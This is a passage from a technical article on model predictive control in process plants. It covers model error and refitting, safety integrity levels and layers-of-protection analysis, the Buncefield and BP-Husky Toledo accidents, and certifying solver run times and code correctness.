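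Aspen Target, a nonlinear product in Qin and Badgwell's survey, had a safeguard for unfamiliar conditions. Its model added a neural network to a linear part. Outside the range of its training data, the output of this kind of network flattens out, so it wrongly predicts that further changes to the inputs will have almost no effect. The software therefore calculated a model confidence index while the controller ran. If the index showed that the network was unreliable, the software gradually turned the network off, leaving only the linear part.

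This removed one source of bad predictions, but the linear part could also be wrong in unfamiliar conditions. A check for extrapolation also would not detect a change in the plant itself if temperatures and flows stayed within the familiar range.

### How an accurate model becomes wrong

Something as simple as a fouled heat exchanger can make a model inaccurate, according to Oil & Gas Journal's *Best practices improve control system performance*. Deposits reduce heat transfer, so the same coolant flow has less effect. Catalysts also lose activity as they age, and a new feedstock may react differently from the one used in the plant test.

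A model can also become wrong without any change in the process equipment, because it includes how the basic loops respond. If a technician retunes a flow loop to act more slowly, every prediction that depends on that flow may be wrong. Darby and colleagues write that such changes have historically required a new plant test, although engineers can in theory recalculate the model if they know the old and new loop settings.

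Suppose fouling removes a fifth of the invented reactor's cooling. Full cooling now lowers the next temperature by 0.8 instead of 1. With the worst disturbance of 0.2, the next temperature is 1.2x − 0.6, which is no higher than x only if x is at most 3. The upper end of the guaranteed range has fallen from 4 to 3, but a controller with the old model still treats 4 as safe.

If the reactor is at 4 and the disturbance stays at 0.2, full cooling gives the following temperatures:

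| Step | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Temperature | 4.20 | 4.44 | 4.73 | 5.07 | 5.49 | 5.99 | 6.58 | 7.30 | 8.16 |

The reactor passes the limit of 8 on the ninth step, although the external disturbance stays within its assumed bound. At full cooling, the model error adds another 0.2.

Feedback can hide this loss until the plant needs its full cooling. Suppose the fouled reactor is held at 2 with no external disturbance. This takes u = −0.5, but the old model predicts −0.4. The controller attributes the difference to a disturbance of 0.1 and keeps the temperature exactly on target, so the operators see nothing wrong. With that disturbance estimate, the old model implies that full cooling could hold the reactor at up to 4.5. The true limit is 4, because the model's error grows with the amount of cooling.

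### Switched on, switched off or boxed in

Model error is one of several reasons why controllers lose value in service. According to Oil & Gas Journal, predictive controllers and plant optimisers commonly lose half their original value within three years. The journal also cites a Shell survey in which advanced controllers were running 86% of the time on average, and a study of ethylene plants by the consultancy Solomon in which the figure was 77%.

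The same article describes four typical outcomes:

| Share of applications | Support | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| 25% | not stated | fail within months |
| 40% | inadequate, with no monitoring | fail within about three years |
| 25% | good, but with no monitoring | continue with reduced benefits |
| 10% | adequate, with online monitoring | deliver increased benefits |

These shares seem to be a practitioner's estimate, since the article cites no study for them and leads into a case study of monitoring software. They are also hard to reconcile with the average uptimes of 77% and 86% found in surveys, unless the surveys left out abandoned controllers. Control Global, a trade magazine, reports that about 65% of advanced control projects without regular model maintenance are turned off in their second and third years. This matches the combined share of failures in the table, so the two figures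 may come from the same source.

Uptime can also overstate how much a controller is doing, because a controller can be switched on and still have almost no freedom to act. In *Switching off*, Boder, a consultant with 39 years in the field, describes visiting a refinery's catalytic cracker where the optimiser had been off for some time. Over the years, operators had narrowed the limits on flows, temperatures and pressures until almost nothing was left to optimise. Boder calls this the most common problem in multivariable controllers.

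Narrower limits also weaken the guarantee. If an operator restricts the reactor's input to |u| ≤ 0.8, the highest temperature that the controller is guaranteed to hold falls from 4 to 3, as it did with fouling, but this time the controller's calculation includes the new limit.

Operators often have understandable reasons for switching off a predictive controller. It may let one output drift from its target to bring another closer to its own, and Forbes and colleagues note that someone used to single loops can see this as an overreaction. Boder adds that some operators miss the training because they were away or new to the control room. When one part of a large controller works badly, operators tend to switch off the whole controller. *Reliability Monitoring for Advanced Process Control Implementations* (2013) reports that some operators return to old habits within months of the vendor leaving,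 and that plants sometimes blame the controller unfairly for an incident.

Saudi Aramco maintains more than 100 predictive controllers at 20 facilities. Its engineers found that plants used the controllers clearly more where operators had attended basic training and communicated well with the engineers. This is the company's own experience rather than a controlled comparison, but it suggests that repairing the model is not enough to keep a controller in use.

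### Finding the error and refitting the model

The most direct check of the model's accuracy compares each measurement with the forecast made one step earlier. *Adaptive Nonlinear Control with Online Identification and Receding-Horizon Optimization* (2026) tracks this error over a sliding window. The check takes little computing time because a typical state estimator has already calculated the forecast. A rise in the objective that the controller minimizes, or an input that stays at its limit, is further evidence that the model has become inaccurate. A departure from the planned path is not enough on its own to trigger refitting, because a disturbance can cause it even when the model is right.

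Even a persistent forecast error may have more than one cause. In the fouled reactor at 2, the error is 0.1, but a lasting change in the feed could produce the same error. An engineer can tell the two apart by moving the reactor to 1. The error falls to 0.05 if the cause is fouling, because the controller uses half as much cooling, but stays at 0.1 if the feed has changed. A controller that holds everything steady produces little useful data, so engineers often have to change the inputs to find out what is wrong.

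Newer testing software makes these moves while the predictive controller is running. It adds small steps to the inputs and tries to keep every variable within its limits. On a catalytic reformer at a Saudi Aramco refinery, engineers moved seven inputs at once and finished the test in about four days, much less time than the original test took. The software can estimate new models automatically, even on a schedule, and load them into the running controller.

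Forbes and colleagues still want an engineer to approve the result. Automatic delay estimates are sometimes wrong, and a stretch of bad data can distort a model. The engineer also needs to know what physical change explains the new numbers. If the refitted model shows weaker cooling, the controller can correctly lower its safe range to 3, but only cleaning the exchanger will restore the range to 4.

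Fully automatic adaptation of the plant model has been slow to arrive. At the time of Qin and Badgwell's survey, only two adaptive predictive controllers were on the market, despite strong demand. Forbes and colleagues considered the need less pressing in 2015, because most chemical processes don't change quickly or often.

Mallick, Boca de Giuli and colleagues (2026), in *Integrated Online Monitoring and Adaptation of Process Model Predictive Controllers*, propose adapting the controller only when performance has become unacceptable. They tested this on a detailed simulation of a district heating network. Their monitor calculates the average and variance of efficiency, cost, limit violations and heat demand over 12-hour windows. It then measures how far these eight features are from 35 days of acceptable operation, taking into account how they normally vary together.

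If the distance stays too large, reinforcement learning first adjusts the controller's penalties and safety margins. If this fails, the scheme refits the prediction model. The adjustments were enough when the supply temperature was one degree below the requested value, and when heat demand moved slightly outside the range of the original data. When demand moved much further outside that range, the scheme had to refit the model.

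The method restores acceptable average performance, which is a weaker aim than never breaking a limit. In these tests, it adapted only after three days of persistent trouble, and the controller's output limits were soft. Mallick and colleagues chose a threshold that would include 95% of normal windows if the features followed a multivariate normal distribution. The features do not strictly follow one, and the researchers call their choice an "informed heuristic".

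### Can data justify a disturbance bound?

Tube MPC and other robust methods need a firm bound on the combined effect of disturbances and model error. The largest error on record is a weak basis for that bound, because a longer record could easily contain a larger error.

Most identification packages in Qin and Badgwell's survey estimated the uncertainty of the fitted model. One package, GLIDE, searched for the region of parameter values that fitted the data almost as well as the best-fitting values. This method accounts for noise in the plant test, but it assumes that the model has the right form and that the plant has not changed since the test. Forbes and colleagues wrote in 2015 that control algorithms did not explicitly use these uncertainty estimates, so engineers could only make the controller more cautious or discard the uncertain models.

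A record without violations only puts an upper limit on the probability of a violation. Suppose engineers check the reactor's forecast once a minute for a day and the error stays within 0.2 all 1,440 times. Even if these were independent samples from an unchanging plant, they would show with 95% confidence only that the probability of a larger error is below about 3 in 1,440, which still allows about three larger errors a day. To show that the probability is below one in a million, the engineers would need about three million readings without a violation, or 5.7 years of data.

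At the same error rate of one in a million, the formula from Dalrymple and colleagues gave a guarantee of only 59% for a year of operation. A plant may well change its catalyst, feedstock or loop settings in 5.7 years, and the earlier readings would then no longer describe the same system. The engineers would also need even more data because successive readings are not independent, since a change in the feed can last for hours.

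*Learning the Integral Quadratic Constraints on Plant-Model Mismatch* (2025) aims to learn constraints on the model error. An integral quadratic constraint limits the error's accumulated effect over time relative to the signals that produce it, so it can describe an error that grows with the input, as in the fouled reactor. Engineers would still need a reason to expect a constraint learned from past operation to hold under new conditions.

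Physics can sometimes provide that reason. A pump has a maximum flow, for example, which limits how quickly the feed can change. But the physical worst case may be much larger than anything in the operating record. If the worst case were 0.5 in the reactor, the guaranteed range would end at 2.5 instead of 4, and the plant would produce less every day to protect against an event that might never happen.

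Engineers can also monitor a bound that they cannot prove. If the fouled reactor is at 4 and the worst disturbance occurs, the old model predicts 3.8 after one step of full cooling, but the thermometer shows 4.2. The error of 0.4 is twice the bound, so a monitor can raise an alarm eight steps before the temperature passes 8. But the controller is already applying full cooling, so preventing the violation requires another action, such as stopping the feed.

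## What prevents an accident when the predictive controller fails?

Plants set further limits above the predictive controller's own to handle emergencies it cannot stop, and they assign each limit to a different person or device.

### Four limits on one temperature

Britain's Health and Safety Executive (HSE) distinguishes between normal and safe operating limits. The control system keeps the plant within the normal limits, and protective systems keep it from exceeding the safe ones. Suppose engineers designed the invented reactor's vessel for temperatures up to 8, the design limit. The other limits might then be as follows.

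| Limit | Reactor temperature | What happens there |
|---|---|---|
| Operating limit | 3 | The predictive controller adds cooling, but may exceed the limit at a penalty |
| Alarm limit | 3.5 | An alarm sounds and an operator intervenes |
| Trip limit | 5.5 | The safety instrumented system shuts the reactor down |
| Design limit | 8 | Any higher temperature may damage the vessel |

Suppose the trip turns off the heating and opens an emergency coolant supply three times as strong as the ordinary cooling. The trip limit must be low enough to protect the vessel even if the predictive controller fails in the worst way, by applying full heating. Full heating and the largest disturbance together would raise a temperature of x to 1.2x + 1.2 in one step. If the trip limit is 5.5 and the safety system takes one reading per step, a reading just below 5.5 would not trigger the trip, and the next could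 be about 7.8. Emergency cooling would then bring the temperature down to 1.2 × 7.8 − 3 + 0.2 = 6.56, and it would keep falling. With a trip limit of 6, the reactor could reach about 8.4 before the trip acted.

An alarm helps little when a failure is this fast. Starting from 3, the temperature would jump to 4.8 and then to 6.96, so the operator would have only one step between the alarm and the trip.

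Real plants also set alarms and relief valves to act at successively higher pressures. The U.S. Chemical Safety Board's *Fatal Naphtha Release and Fire at BP-Husky Toledo Refinery* (2024) describes a crude oil distillation tower that ran at 25 to 28 pounds per square inch before the upset that day. Its high-pressure alarm was set at 32, and its five relief valves opened at 38 to 40.

Operators can usually change the predictive controller's limits, but changes to a safety instrumented system must be formally documented, reviewed and approved. According to Boder, the limits that operators can change may include some that the plant calls safety limits.

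### When the valve-level loops take over

After an operator switches off MPC, the basic loops normally keep running, but what they protect depends on which quantity each one holds.

Suppose the reactor is at 3, the coolant is set at u = −0.6, and the predictive controller stops. If the loop below it controls only the coolant flow, it will hold that flow whatever the temperature does. A lasting disturbance of 0.2 then produces these temperatures:

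| Step | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Temperature | 3.20 | 3.44 | 3.73 | 4.07 | 4.49 | 4.99 | 5.58 |

The alarm sounds at step 3, four steps before the trip acts at step 7. Ordinary cooling can reverse the temperature rise only while the temperature is below 4, and by step 4 it is too late for that. The operator would then have to stop the feed or trip the reactor by hand.

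If the basic loop instead controls the temperature, with the rule u = −0.6 − 0.7(x − 3), the reactor stays between 2.6 and 3.4 for any disturbance up to 0.2. The plant loses the benefit of optimisation but remains stable. The simulated plant in *OperAItor* (2026) has eight basic loops of this kind, updated once a minute, which hold the temperatures, pressures and liquid levels of a reactor and a distillation column. An AI agent supervises the plant by changing the loops' set points within permitted ranges. A backup controller in guaranteed-safe AI would similarly have to keep the system safe without the component it replaces.

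The handover requires some engineering. ABB, which makes control systems, describes the signals that an external predictive controller must exchange with the basic loops. Some show which loops will accept the predictive controller's set points and whether a loop's output has reached its limit. A regular "heartbeat" signal shows that the predictive controller is still running.

A failed sensor can disable the fallback too. Yokogawa's *EJX930A User Manual* describes a basic control block that an engineer can configure to switch to manual and suspend control when its input signal is bad. The unstable reactor would then be back in the first case, with a fixed coolant flow and a rising temperature.

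Operators may also switch to manual control on purpose, and any proof about the predictive controller then stops applying. Boder compares MPC to cruise control, which a driver turns off in a traffic jam, and notes that operators can turn off MPC during a major disturbance or a shutdown.

### From alarms to containment walls

An alarm, one of the layers beyond basic control, depends on a person noticing it, understanding it and acting in time. HSE typically assumes that an operator in a well-designed system fails to take the correct action one time in ten. Exceptional care over alarms, instructions and training may reduce this to one in a hundred.

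The safety instrumented system replaces the operator's judgement with a fixed rule. For each hazard, it has a safety function made up of one or more sensors, a logic unit and usually a valve. If the reading passes the trip limit, the logic unit opens or closes the valve, and the process must then stay in its safe state until someone resets the system.

Some trips only cut the power or close a valve. Others, such as the reactor's emergency cooling, need a working supply of coolant. HSE warns that these active measures depend heavily on utilities. If the emergency coolant came from the same pump as the ordinary coolant, one pump failure could cause the emergency and disable the emergency cooling.

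A relief valve opens when the pressure in the vessel overcomes a spring, and sends the excess fluid to a flare or another safe place. It needs no computer, but it protects only against excess pressure, and only up to the flow engineers sized it for. Containment and emergency response come last. A bund, which is a wall around a storage tank, should stop spilled liquid from spreading. Emergency crews and evacuation plans deal with whatever gets past it.

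### How reliable must a trip be?

IEC 61511 is the International Electrotechnical Commission's standard for safety instrumented systems in the process industry. Its first edition (IEC, 2003) defined four safety integrity levels (SILs). For functions that act only on demand, such as a trip, the level depends on the average probability that the function fails when needed.

| Level | Fails when needed | Reduces risk by a factor of |
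|---|---|---|
| SIL 1 | 1 in 10 to 1 in 100 | 10 to 100 |
| SIL 2 | 1 in 100 to 1 in 1,000 | 100 to 1,000 |
| SIL 3 | 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 10,000 | 1,000 to 10,000 |
| SIL 4 | 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 100,000 | 10,000 to 100,000 |

A function that fails exactly one time in a hundred belongs to SIL 1. IEC advises plants to avoid SIL 4 where they reasonably can, because its performance is hard to achieve and maintain.

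The level applies to the whole function, so a reliable logic unit cannot make up for a valve that sticks. The level also depends on how often technicians test the equipment, because a stuck valve may give no sign until someone tests it or it has to move. If a valve sticks on average once in 50 years and technicians test it every year, the fault goes unnoticed for half a year on average, so the valve is unable to work about 1% of the time. With a test every five years, the figure rises to about 5%.

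Bypassing a trip for repair or testing has the same effect. Four days in bypass is about 1% of a year, enough to double the failure probability of a trip that otherwise fails one time in a hundred. *The long awaited IEC 61511 edition 2* (Derbyshire, 2016) reports that the second edition of the standard requires plants to set a maximum bypass time and provide other protection during the bypass.

### What ordinary control may claim

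Under the standard, engineers can rely much less on the basic process control system, the ordinary system that runs the plant. Unless they have designed this system to the safety standard, the 2003 edition does not allow them to assume a dangerous failure rate below 10⁻⁵ per hour, or about one dangerous failure every 11 years. HSE uses the same figure.

Ordinary control can serve as a protection layer, for example by closing a feed valve when the liquid level is too high. The first edition required the risk reduction factor claimed for such a layer to be below 10, and the second edition raises the limit to include 10. The second edition also lets engineers claim at most two protection layers from the control system in any one accident sequence, or one if a failure of that system starts the sequence.

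These claims also depend on independence. Ed Marszal, an engineer at the consultancy Kenexis, warns in its *Functional Safety Podcast* that a second processor on standby is not enough, because both processors may run the same faulty program.

IEC requires engineers to assess whether one cause could disable several layers of protection, and gives the example of material that plugs both a relief valve and a sensor. Ordinary control must also be separate enough that its failure cannot compromise the safety functions. A plant may not use the same sensor or valve for both control and a trip if that device's failure would create the emergency that the trip must handle, unless an analysis shows that the overall risk is acceptable.

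These rules still apply to a predictive controller that has a mathematical proof. To claim a risk reduction above 10, the plant would have to design the control system to the safety standard, including its hardware, software, testing and maintenance. The proof could be part of the evidence, but it does not cover a broken thermometer or a stuck valve.

The second edition, published in 2016 and amended in 2017, is still the current version of part 1, which contains the requirements (IEC, 2026). The parent standard, IEC 61508, is under revision, and The 61508 Association's *Standards Development* gives early 2027 as the expected date for the third edition.

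### One accident in a million years

Engineers often combine these figures in a layer of protection analysis. They take one accident sequence, estimate how often it starts, and multiply by the probability that each layer fails. Suppose ordinary control of the reactor fails dangerously once in ten years, and the operator fails to respond to the alarm one time in ten. The trip and the relief valve each fail one time in a hundred. The expected number of accidents per year is

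0.1 × 0.1 × 0.01 × 0.01 = 0.000001

or one in a million years. As *Cyber LOPA* (2020) points out, this kind of analysis assumes that all the layers are independent.

Suppose control fails because a thermometer is stuck at a low reading. If the alarm uses the same thermometer, it will never sound. The table shows how shared sensors change the result.

| Arrangement | Accidents per year | One accident in |
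|---|---|---|
| All layers independent | 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.01 × 0.01 | 1,000,000 years |
| Alarm shares the failed sensor | 0.1 × 1 × 0.01 × 0.01 | 100,000 years |
| Alarm and trip share the failed sensor | 0.1 × 1 × 1 × 0.01 | 1,000 years |

The second row assumes that every control failure comes from this sensor. If only half of them do, the risk is 5.5 times the original figure instead of ten times.

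A rare common cause of failure can also add more risk than was calculated for independent failures. Independent failures would disable both the trip and the relief valve in one emergency out of 10,000. If solid deposits also block both in one emergency out of 1,000, the accident rate rises elevenfold, although each device still looks highly reliable on its own.

The same arithmetic determines how reliable the trip must be. Without the trip, the plant would have one accident in 10,000 years, even with the other independent layers working as assumed. If the plant's target is one accident in a million years, the trip must reduce the risk by a factor of 100, which SIL 1 just covers. If the alarm uses the same sensor that failed, it gives no protection, and the trip must reduce the risk by a factor of 1,000, which requires SIL 2.

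The figure of one accident in a million years is for one accident sequence at one plant. A thousand plants with a hundred such sequences each would have an accident about once every ten years.

A better predictive controller barely changes the official risk calculation. Even if the controller almost never failed, the limit for ordinary control would only let the plant assume one failure about every 11 years instead of every 10. Removing the trip would make the calculated risk 100 times higher.

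### Buncefield: three alarms on one gauge

The COMAH Competent Authority's *Buncefield*, an official British report, describes an accident in which several warnings failed together because they shared equipment. On the night of 10 December 2005, a pipeline was filling a petrol tank at the Buncefield oil depot, north of London. At 3:05 a.m. the tank's level gauge stuck. The tank's three high-level alarms all used this gauge, so none sounded.

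A separate switch, set at a higher level, should have closed the pipeline valves automatically. Its test lever needed a padlock to hold it in the working position. The company that installed the switch thought the padlock was only meant to prevent tampering and did not fit it, which left the switch inoperable. The usual calculation assumes that a test finds faults and leaves the device working, but technicians left this switch disabled after a test.

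Petrol began to overflow at 5:37 a.m., and the vapour exploded soon after 6:00. More than 40 people were injured, and the fire lasted five days. The bunds leaked at their joints and where pipes passed through the walls, so fuel and firefighting water reached the groundwater.

The gauge had stuck 14 times in just over three months. Staff often freed it without recording the fault, and management let the depot rely on a gauge and a switch that were both unreliable. The Competent Authority does not identify predictive control as one of the causes. Supervisors managed the filling by watching the gauge readings and waiting for the alarms.

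### Toledo: safeguards in the wrong place

The layers of protection at the BP-Husky refinery near Toledo, Ohio, failed for a different reason. On 20 September 2022, a leak forced operators to shut down a unit that processed naphtha, a light, flammable liquid. The crude oil tower upstream kept running but became unstable. That evening, a drum at the top of the tower filled rapidly, and an operator sent the excess naphtha to a gas plant that was supposed to be bypassed.

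The naphtha overflowed a tower there and ran through an open bypass line into a drum that normally held only fuel gas. Two workers tried to empty the drum and released naphtha onto the ground. The vapour ignited and killed them both.

The refinery had identified three kinds of safeguard against an overflow. The U.S. Chemical Safety Board found that none could be relied on to stop it:

- The relief valves protected the tower against excess pressure, but the liquid could leave through the bypass without raising the pressure enough to open them.
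- The safety instrumented systems protected the furnaces downstream, so they could act only after liquid had entered the fuel gas pipes.
- The alarms depended on operators, who received 3,712 of them in about 12 hours. This is an average of 52 every ten minutes, when more than ten is already too many for a person to handle effectively.

An automatic interlock could have closed the naphtha valve when the tower's level became too high. The Board found that designers may have deleted such an interlock in 2016 because a generic risk analysis had concluded that a relief valve was enough. After the accident, the refinery limited how far the naphtha valve can open, which in MPC terms is a hard constraint on an input. The limit cut the valve's maximum flow from an estimated 30,000 barrels a day to about 10,000.

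The Board does not mention predictive control in the cause or the five contributing factors it lists. The two accidents were chosen because their safeguards failed, so they cannot show how often layers fail together or how often predictive control contributes to accidents elsewhere.

### Simple devices or safety limits inside MPC?

HSE recommends simple technical solutions over complex ones for protection. A trip compares one measurement with one number, so technicians can test it without understanding the optimiser, and it still works if the plant-wide model is wrong. Skogestad (2023) makes a related case for everyday control in *Advanced control using decomposition and simple elements*. He argues that engineers can control complex processes by combining simple elements, even with limited information about the plant. He also rejects the view that MPC can solve every control problem.

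Simple devices still depend on some model of the process. The reactor's trip limit of 5.5 assumes a growth factor of 1.2. With a factor of 1.3, the temperature could rise from just under 5.5 to 8.35 before the trip acted. At Toledo, engineers had considered the pressure in the tower but missed the route the liquid would take. Buncefield's switch was simple and separate from the gauge, but it failed because nobody who worked with it understood the padlock.

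There is also a good case for acting before an interlock shuts the plant down. *Large reasoning models for abnormal situation management in safety-critical industrial processes* (2026) describes a gap between basic control, which cannot correct severe disturbances, and the interlock. It fills this gap with a reasoning model that receives the distance to each limit and the estimated time until the plant reaches it. Software checks each action the model proposes, and the model can revise a rejected action once.

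A predictive controller could do similar work. If it planned to keep the reactor below 4, where full cooling can still overcome the worst disturbance, fewer disturbances would trigger the trip. Halving the number of emergencies would halve the expected number of accidents, as long as the other layers stayed equally reliable. Fewer emergencies would also mean avoiding some shutdowns, which can themselves be dangerous. At Toledo, shutting down one unit left the crude tower with too few places to send its naphtha. IEC requires designers to look for combinations of individually safe states that create a new hazard, such as several units releasing gas to the same flare at once. Unlike a trip on one vessel, a controller with a model of the whole plant could account for these connections.

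Even a simple forecast might have exposed the stuck gauge at Buncefield. Petrol was arriving at a rate of at least 550 cubic metres an hour, so ten minutes of filling should have added over 90 cubic metres if nothing was leaving the tank. Later versions of the gauge software could raise an alarm when the measured level did not match the filling data.

A predictive controller accounts only for the connections in its model. If the model had represented the Toledo gas plant as fully bypassed, the controller could have made the same mistake as the operators. The controller also shares sensors with basic control, and operators may turn it off during the upsets in which its safety limits would matter most. Safety limits are therefore worth adding to MPC to reduce the number of emergencies, but they do not justify removing a trip or choosing a less reliable one.

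## Can the optimiser and its software be verified too?

Every proof about a predictive controller assumes that the optimiser returns a permitted plan before the next move is due. Suppose the reactor is at 4 with no disturbance, and the heat-seeking controller, whose plans must end between −5 and 5, applies u = 0.2. The temperature rises to exactly 5, and the controller must now switch to full cooling. If the optimiser is still searching at the deadline and the equipment keeps its last setting, the next temperature is 1.2 × 5 + 0.2 = 6.2, which is too hot for even full cooling to bring the reactor back.

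Several faults could have this effect:

- The optimiser works by repeated improvement, and a hard problem may take many more iterations than usual.
- Rounding errors can make an optimiser cycle through the same few guesses forever.
- A programmer may have made a mistake, such as a wrong sign.
- The data may be stale. If the thermometer reading froze at 4, even a perfect optimiser would choose u = 0.2 again.

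A solver that finishes late can disturb the system it controls. In *On Real-Time Feasibility of High-Rate MPC*, Wikner, Arnström and Axehill (2026) flew a 29-gram drone whose controller had to solve a new optimisation problem every 2 milliseconds. When they lowered the penalty on control effort to improve tracking, the solver missed its deadline during a descent and the drone dropped below its intended height. A controller that acts once a minute has 30,000 times as long to solve each problem, but the problem may be far larger.

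### Any plan that is no worse than the old one

Scokaert, Mayne and Rawlings (1999) showed in *Suboptimal model predictive control (feasibility implies stability)* that, under mild conditions, a controller is stable even if its optimiser doesn't find the best plan. The usual stability proof still holds for any plan that satisfies the constraints and has an objective value no higher than that of the previous plan shifted by one step.

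For example, after the one-step controller moved the reactor from 1 to 0.4, the shifted plan consists of only the terminal action, u = −0.28, and has an objective value of 0.318. The lowest possible value is 0.314, at u = −0.32. Every input from −0.36 to −0.28 does at least as well as the shifted plan, so the optimiser may stop at any of them.

Close to the target, the plan's cost must also be no higher than the terminal cost of the present state. Otherwise the plant could reach its target while the controller still held an old plan that would push it away again. *Conditions under which suboptimal nonlinear MPC is inherently robust* (Pannocchia, Rawlings and Wright, 2011) proves that a controller that follows these rules tolerates small disturbances just as one with a perfect optimiser does, a conclusion the paper calls "somewhat surprising".

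If the optimiser fails, the controller can use the shifted plan, as in the algorithm that Allan and colleagues describe. For the reactor at 5, the next move in that plan is −1, the full cooling it needs.

Checking a plan is also much easier than finding one. A short program can run the model forward, compare each value with its limit and add up the cost. For the drone, with 12 states, four inputs and 15 steps, the forecast takes about 3,000 multiplications, while finding the plan may require solving dozens of sets of equations. If the optimiser had a wrong sign, the checker would reject the bad plans, so the plant would lose some profit but the guarantee would still hold.

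The checker must be correct and finish on time. It can detect a stale reading only if the reading has a time stamp. It also needs a valid plan to fall back on, and a large disturbance can invalidate the shifted plan. Pannocchia and colleagues point out that any controller with limits on the plant's state needs a way to handle infeasible problems, because nobody can guarantee that disturbances will stay within the assumed range. Most industrial controllers also lack a terminal set, so their shifted plans are not guaranteed to keep outputs within limits.

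An optimiser that stops early may return a plan that slightly breaks a limit. *Linear model predictive control based on approximate optimal control inputs* (2013) proposes tightening the limits to allow for this. If the optimiser's plans can overshoot by up to 0.05, for example, the reactor's controller should plan for a limit of 4.95 instead of 5.

### Counting the solver's steps in advance

A designer can also try to prove that the solver will always finish in time. Many controllers use an active-set solver, which searches for the limits that the best plan will reach. It guesses a set of limits, solves linear equations as if the plan reached exactly those, then adds or drops one limit and tries again. In the worst case, the number of iterations can grow exponentially with the number of variables, but in practice it is usually far smaller.

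For the one-step controller whose plans must end between −1.4 and 1.4, a designer can work out the exact maximum number of solver iterations by hand. The controller accepts temperatures from −2 to 2. The solver first ignores the limits and gets u = −0.8x. If x is between −1.25 and 1.25, the equipment can supply this input and the solver stops. Otherwise, the solver adds the limit on the input and solves once more. The maximum is therefore two iterations, even though the range contains infinitely many temperatures.

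Cimini and Bemporad published an exact analysis of this kind for active-set solvers in 2017. *A Unifying Complexity Certification Framework for Active-Set Methods for Convex Quadratic Programming* (Arnström and Axehill, 2020) extended the approach to a wider family of solvers. Its algorithm divides the possible plant states and set points into regions, and within each region the solver takes the same sequence of steps. For an F-16 aircraft controller with five variables and 12 limits, one version of the analysis took about nine minutes and produced 93,064 regions. The worst case was 24 iterations, whereas random tests run for the same length of time never found more than 15.

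Arnström, Broman and Axehill (2023), in *Exact Worst-Case Execution-Time Analysis for Implicit Model Predictive Control*, convert these counts into time. The solver executes the same instructions for every problem in a region, so they time one problem from each region on the actual processor and take the longest result. This result is exact if the processor starts each calculation in a known condition and nothing interrupts it.

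Wikner and colleagues applied this method to their drone and timed 1,179,415 problems. The same number of random tests missed the worst case and wrongly suggested that the solver would always meet its deadline. They then limited the analysis to states near those recorded in flight and found a worst case of 1.375 milliseconds. That figure holds only while the drone stays near those states, and a collision or a strong gust might push it away from them. They also had to relax some assumptions about the processor because of the drone's operating system, and their analysis did not include rounding. In *Lift, Partition, and Project* (2022), Arnström and Axehill warn that a certificate that ignores rounding may give a finite number of iterations for a solver that never stops.

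Interior-point solvers, which approach the best plan from inside the permitted region, can avoid this mapping of regions. For some of them, the maximum number of iterations depends only on the size of the problem and the required accuracy. Wu, Che and colleagues (2026), in *Time-Certified and Efficient NMPC via Koopman Operator*, give this bound for n variables and accuracy ε, rounded up to a whole number:

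```
N = log(2n/ε) / ( −2 log(1 − 0.2348/√(2n)) )
```

In tests on simulated waves, with 1,040 variables and an accuracy of one in a million, the solver never needed more than 76 iterations, though the formula allows 2,079. At the measured speed, 2,079 iterations would take about 59 milliseconds, but the simulated controller acted every 10 milliseconds. The bound therefore does not prove that the solver will always be fast enough, although it was in every test. For a plant whose controller acts once a minute, 59 milliseconds would be no problem.

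The bound applies only when every limit is a simple range for one variable. To put the control problem in this form, Wu and colleagues let the optimiser choose the future states along with the inputs, and penalised any disagreement with the plant model instead of forbidding it. With the reactor at 8, a plan could list a next temperature of 8, although the model predicts 8.6 even under full cooling. The problem always has a solution, but the state limits are in effect soft.

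*EIQP* (Wu, Xiao and Braatz, 2025) avoids this compromise with a solver for general quadratic programs. The solver's iteration count also depends only on the problem's size, and it can detect an infeasible problem so that a backup controller can take over. Wu, Che and colleagues note in their later paper that the certificate makes this solver considerably slower in practice. Problems that include on/off decisions, such as whether to start a second pump, are harder still. *Parallel Domain-Decomposition Algorithms for Complexity Certification of Branch-and-Bound Algorithms* (2025) proposes spreading their certification over many processors to handle larger problems.

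### Replacing the solver with a table

Explicit MPC does all the optimising before the controller goes into service. For the one-step controller above, the complete answer fits in a small table:

| Reactor temperature | Input |
|---|---|
| −2 to −1.25 | 1 |
| −1.25 to 1.25 | −0.8x |
| 1.25 to 2 | −1 |

The controller only has to find the right row, so its worst-case time is easy to establish. An engineer can also inspect every rule before the plant starts.

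The difficulty is that the table can have too many rows. Each planned input can be at its lower limit, at its upper limit or in between, so ten moves of one input allow up to 3¹⁰, or 59,049, combinations, and ten moves of two inputs allow about 3.5 billion. Many combinations never occur in a best plan, but Arnström and colleagues still consider explicit MPC practical only for small problems, because the table soon exceeds the memory of an embedded processor. A neural network trained to imitate the controller uses less memory, but its errors must then be bounded separately.

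Refinery operators also change limits and take inputs out of service, so engineers would have to include these changes in the table or compute a new table for each combination of limits and available inputs.

### Proving that the code is correct

An iteration count describes an algorithm, not the program that the plant runs. *Experiments in Verification of Linear Model Predictive Control* (2018) makes this criticism of Cimini and Bemporad's work, and generates solver code along with material for formally verifying it.

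*Verification and Validation of Convex Optimization Algorithms for Model Predictive Control* (Cohen, Feron and Garoche, 2020) presents a tool that turns a text description of a controller into C code with a contract for each function. The contract states what must be true before the function runs and what will be true afterwards. The software analyser Frama-C converts the contracts into logical formulas, and an automatic prover tries to prove each one. Together, the proofs establish that the solver returns a permitted, nearly optimal plan within a fixed number of iterations.

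They chose the ellipsoid method, which is slow but comparatively easy to reason about. It starts with an ellipsoid (a stretched ball) that contains every permitted plan. Each iteration cuts the ellipsoid through its centre, discards the half that cannot contain the best plan, and encloses the other half in a smaller ellipsoid. The volume shrinks by at least a known factor each time, so the designer can calculate how many iterations are enough.

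The example was a simulated laboratory helicopter with six states and two inputs, which had to land without hitting the ground on the way. With a six-step forecast, the solver needed 5,528 iterations. Cohen and colleagues enlarged each ellipsoid by about 0.07% so that rounding could never exclude the best plan. This raised the number of iterations to 6,817. One solution took about 0.2 seconds on a desktop computer, within the controller's half-second time step.

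The guarantee has several gaps. Cohen and colleagues worked out the rounding errors by hand, and no software checked that part. The proof assumes that the starting state stays within a set distance of the target, where a permitted plan exists. It covers the solver but does not show that the helicopter is stable or that its model is right. It also applies only to the C source code, so it assumes that the compiler and processor work correctly.

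### From small examples to an olefins plant

The table shows the largest example for each kind of certificate, by the number of values that the optimiser must choose.

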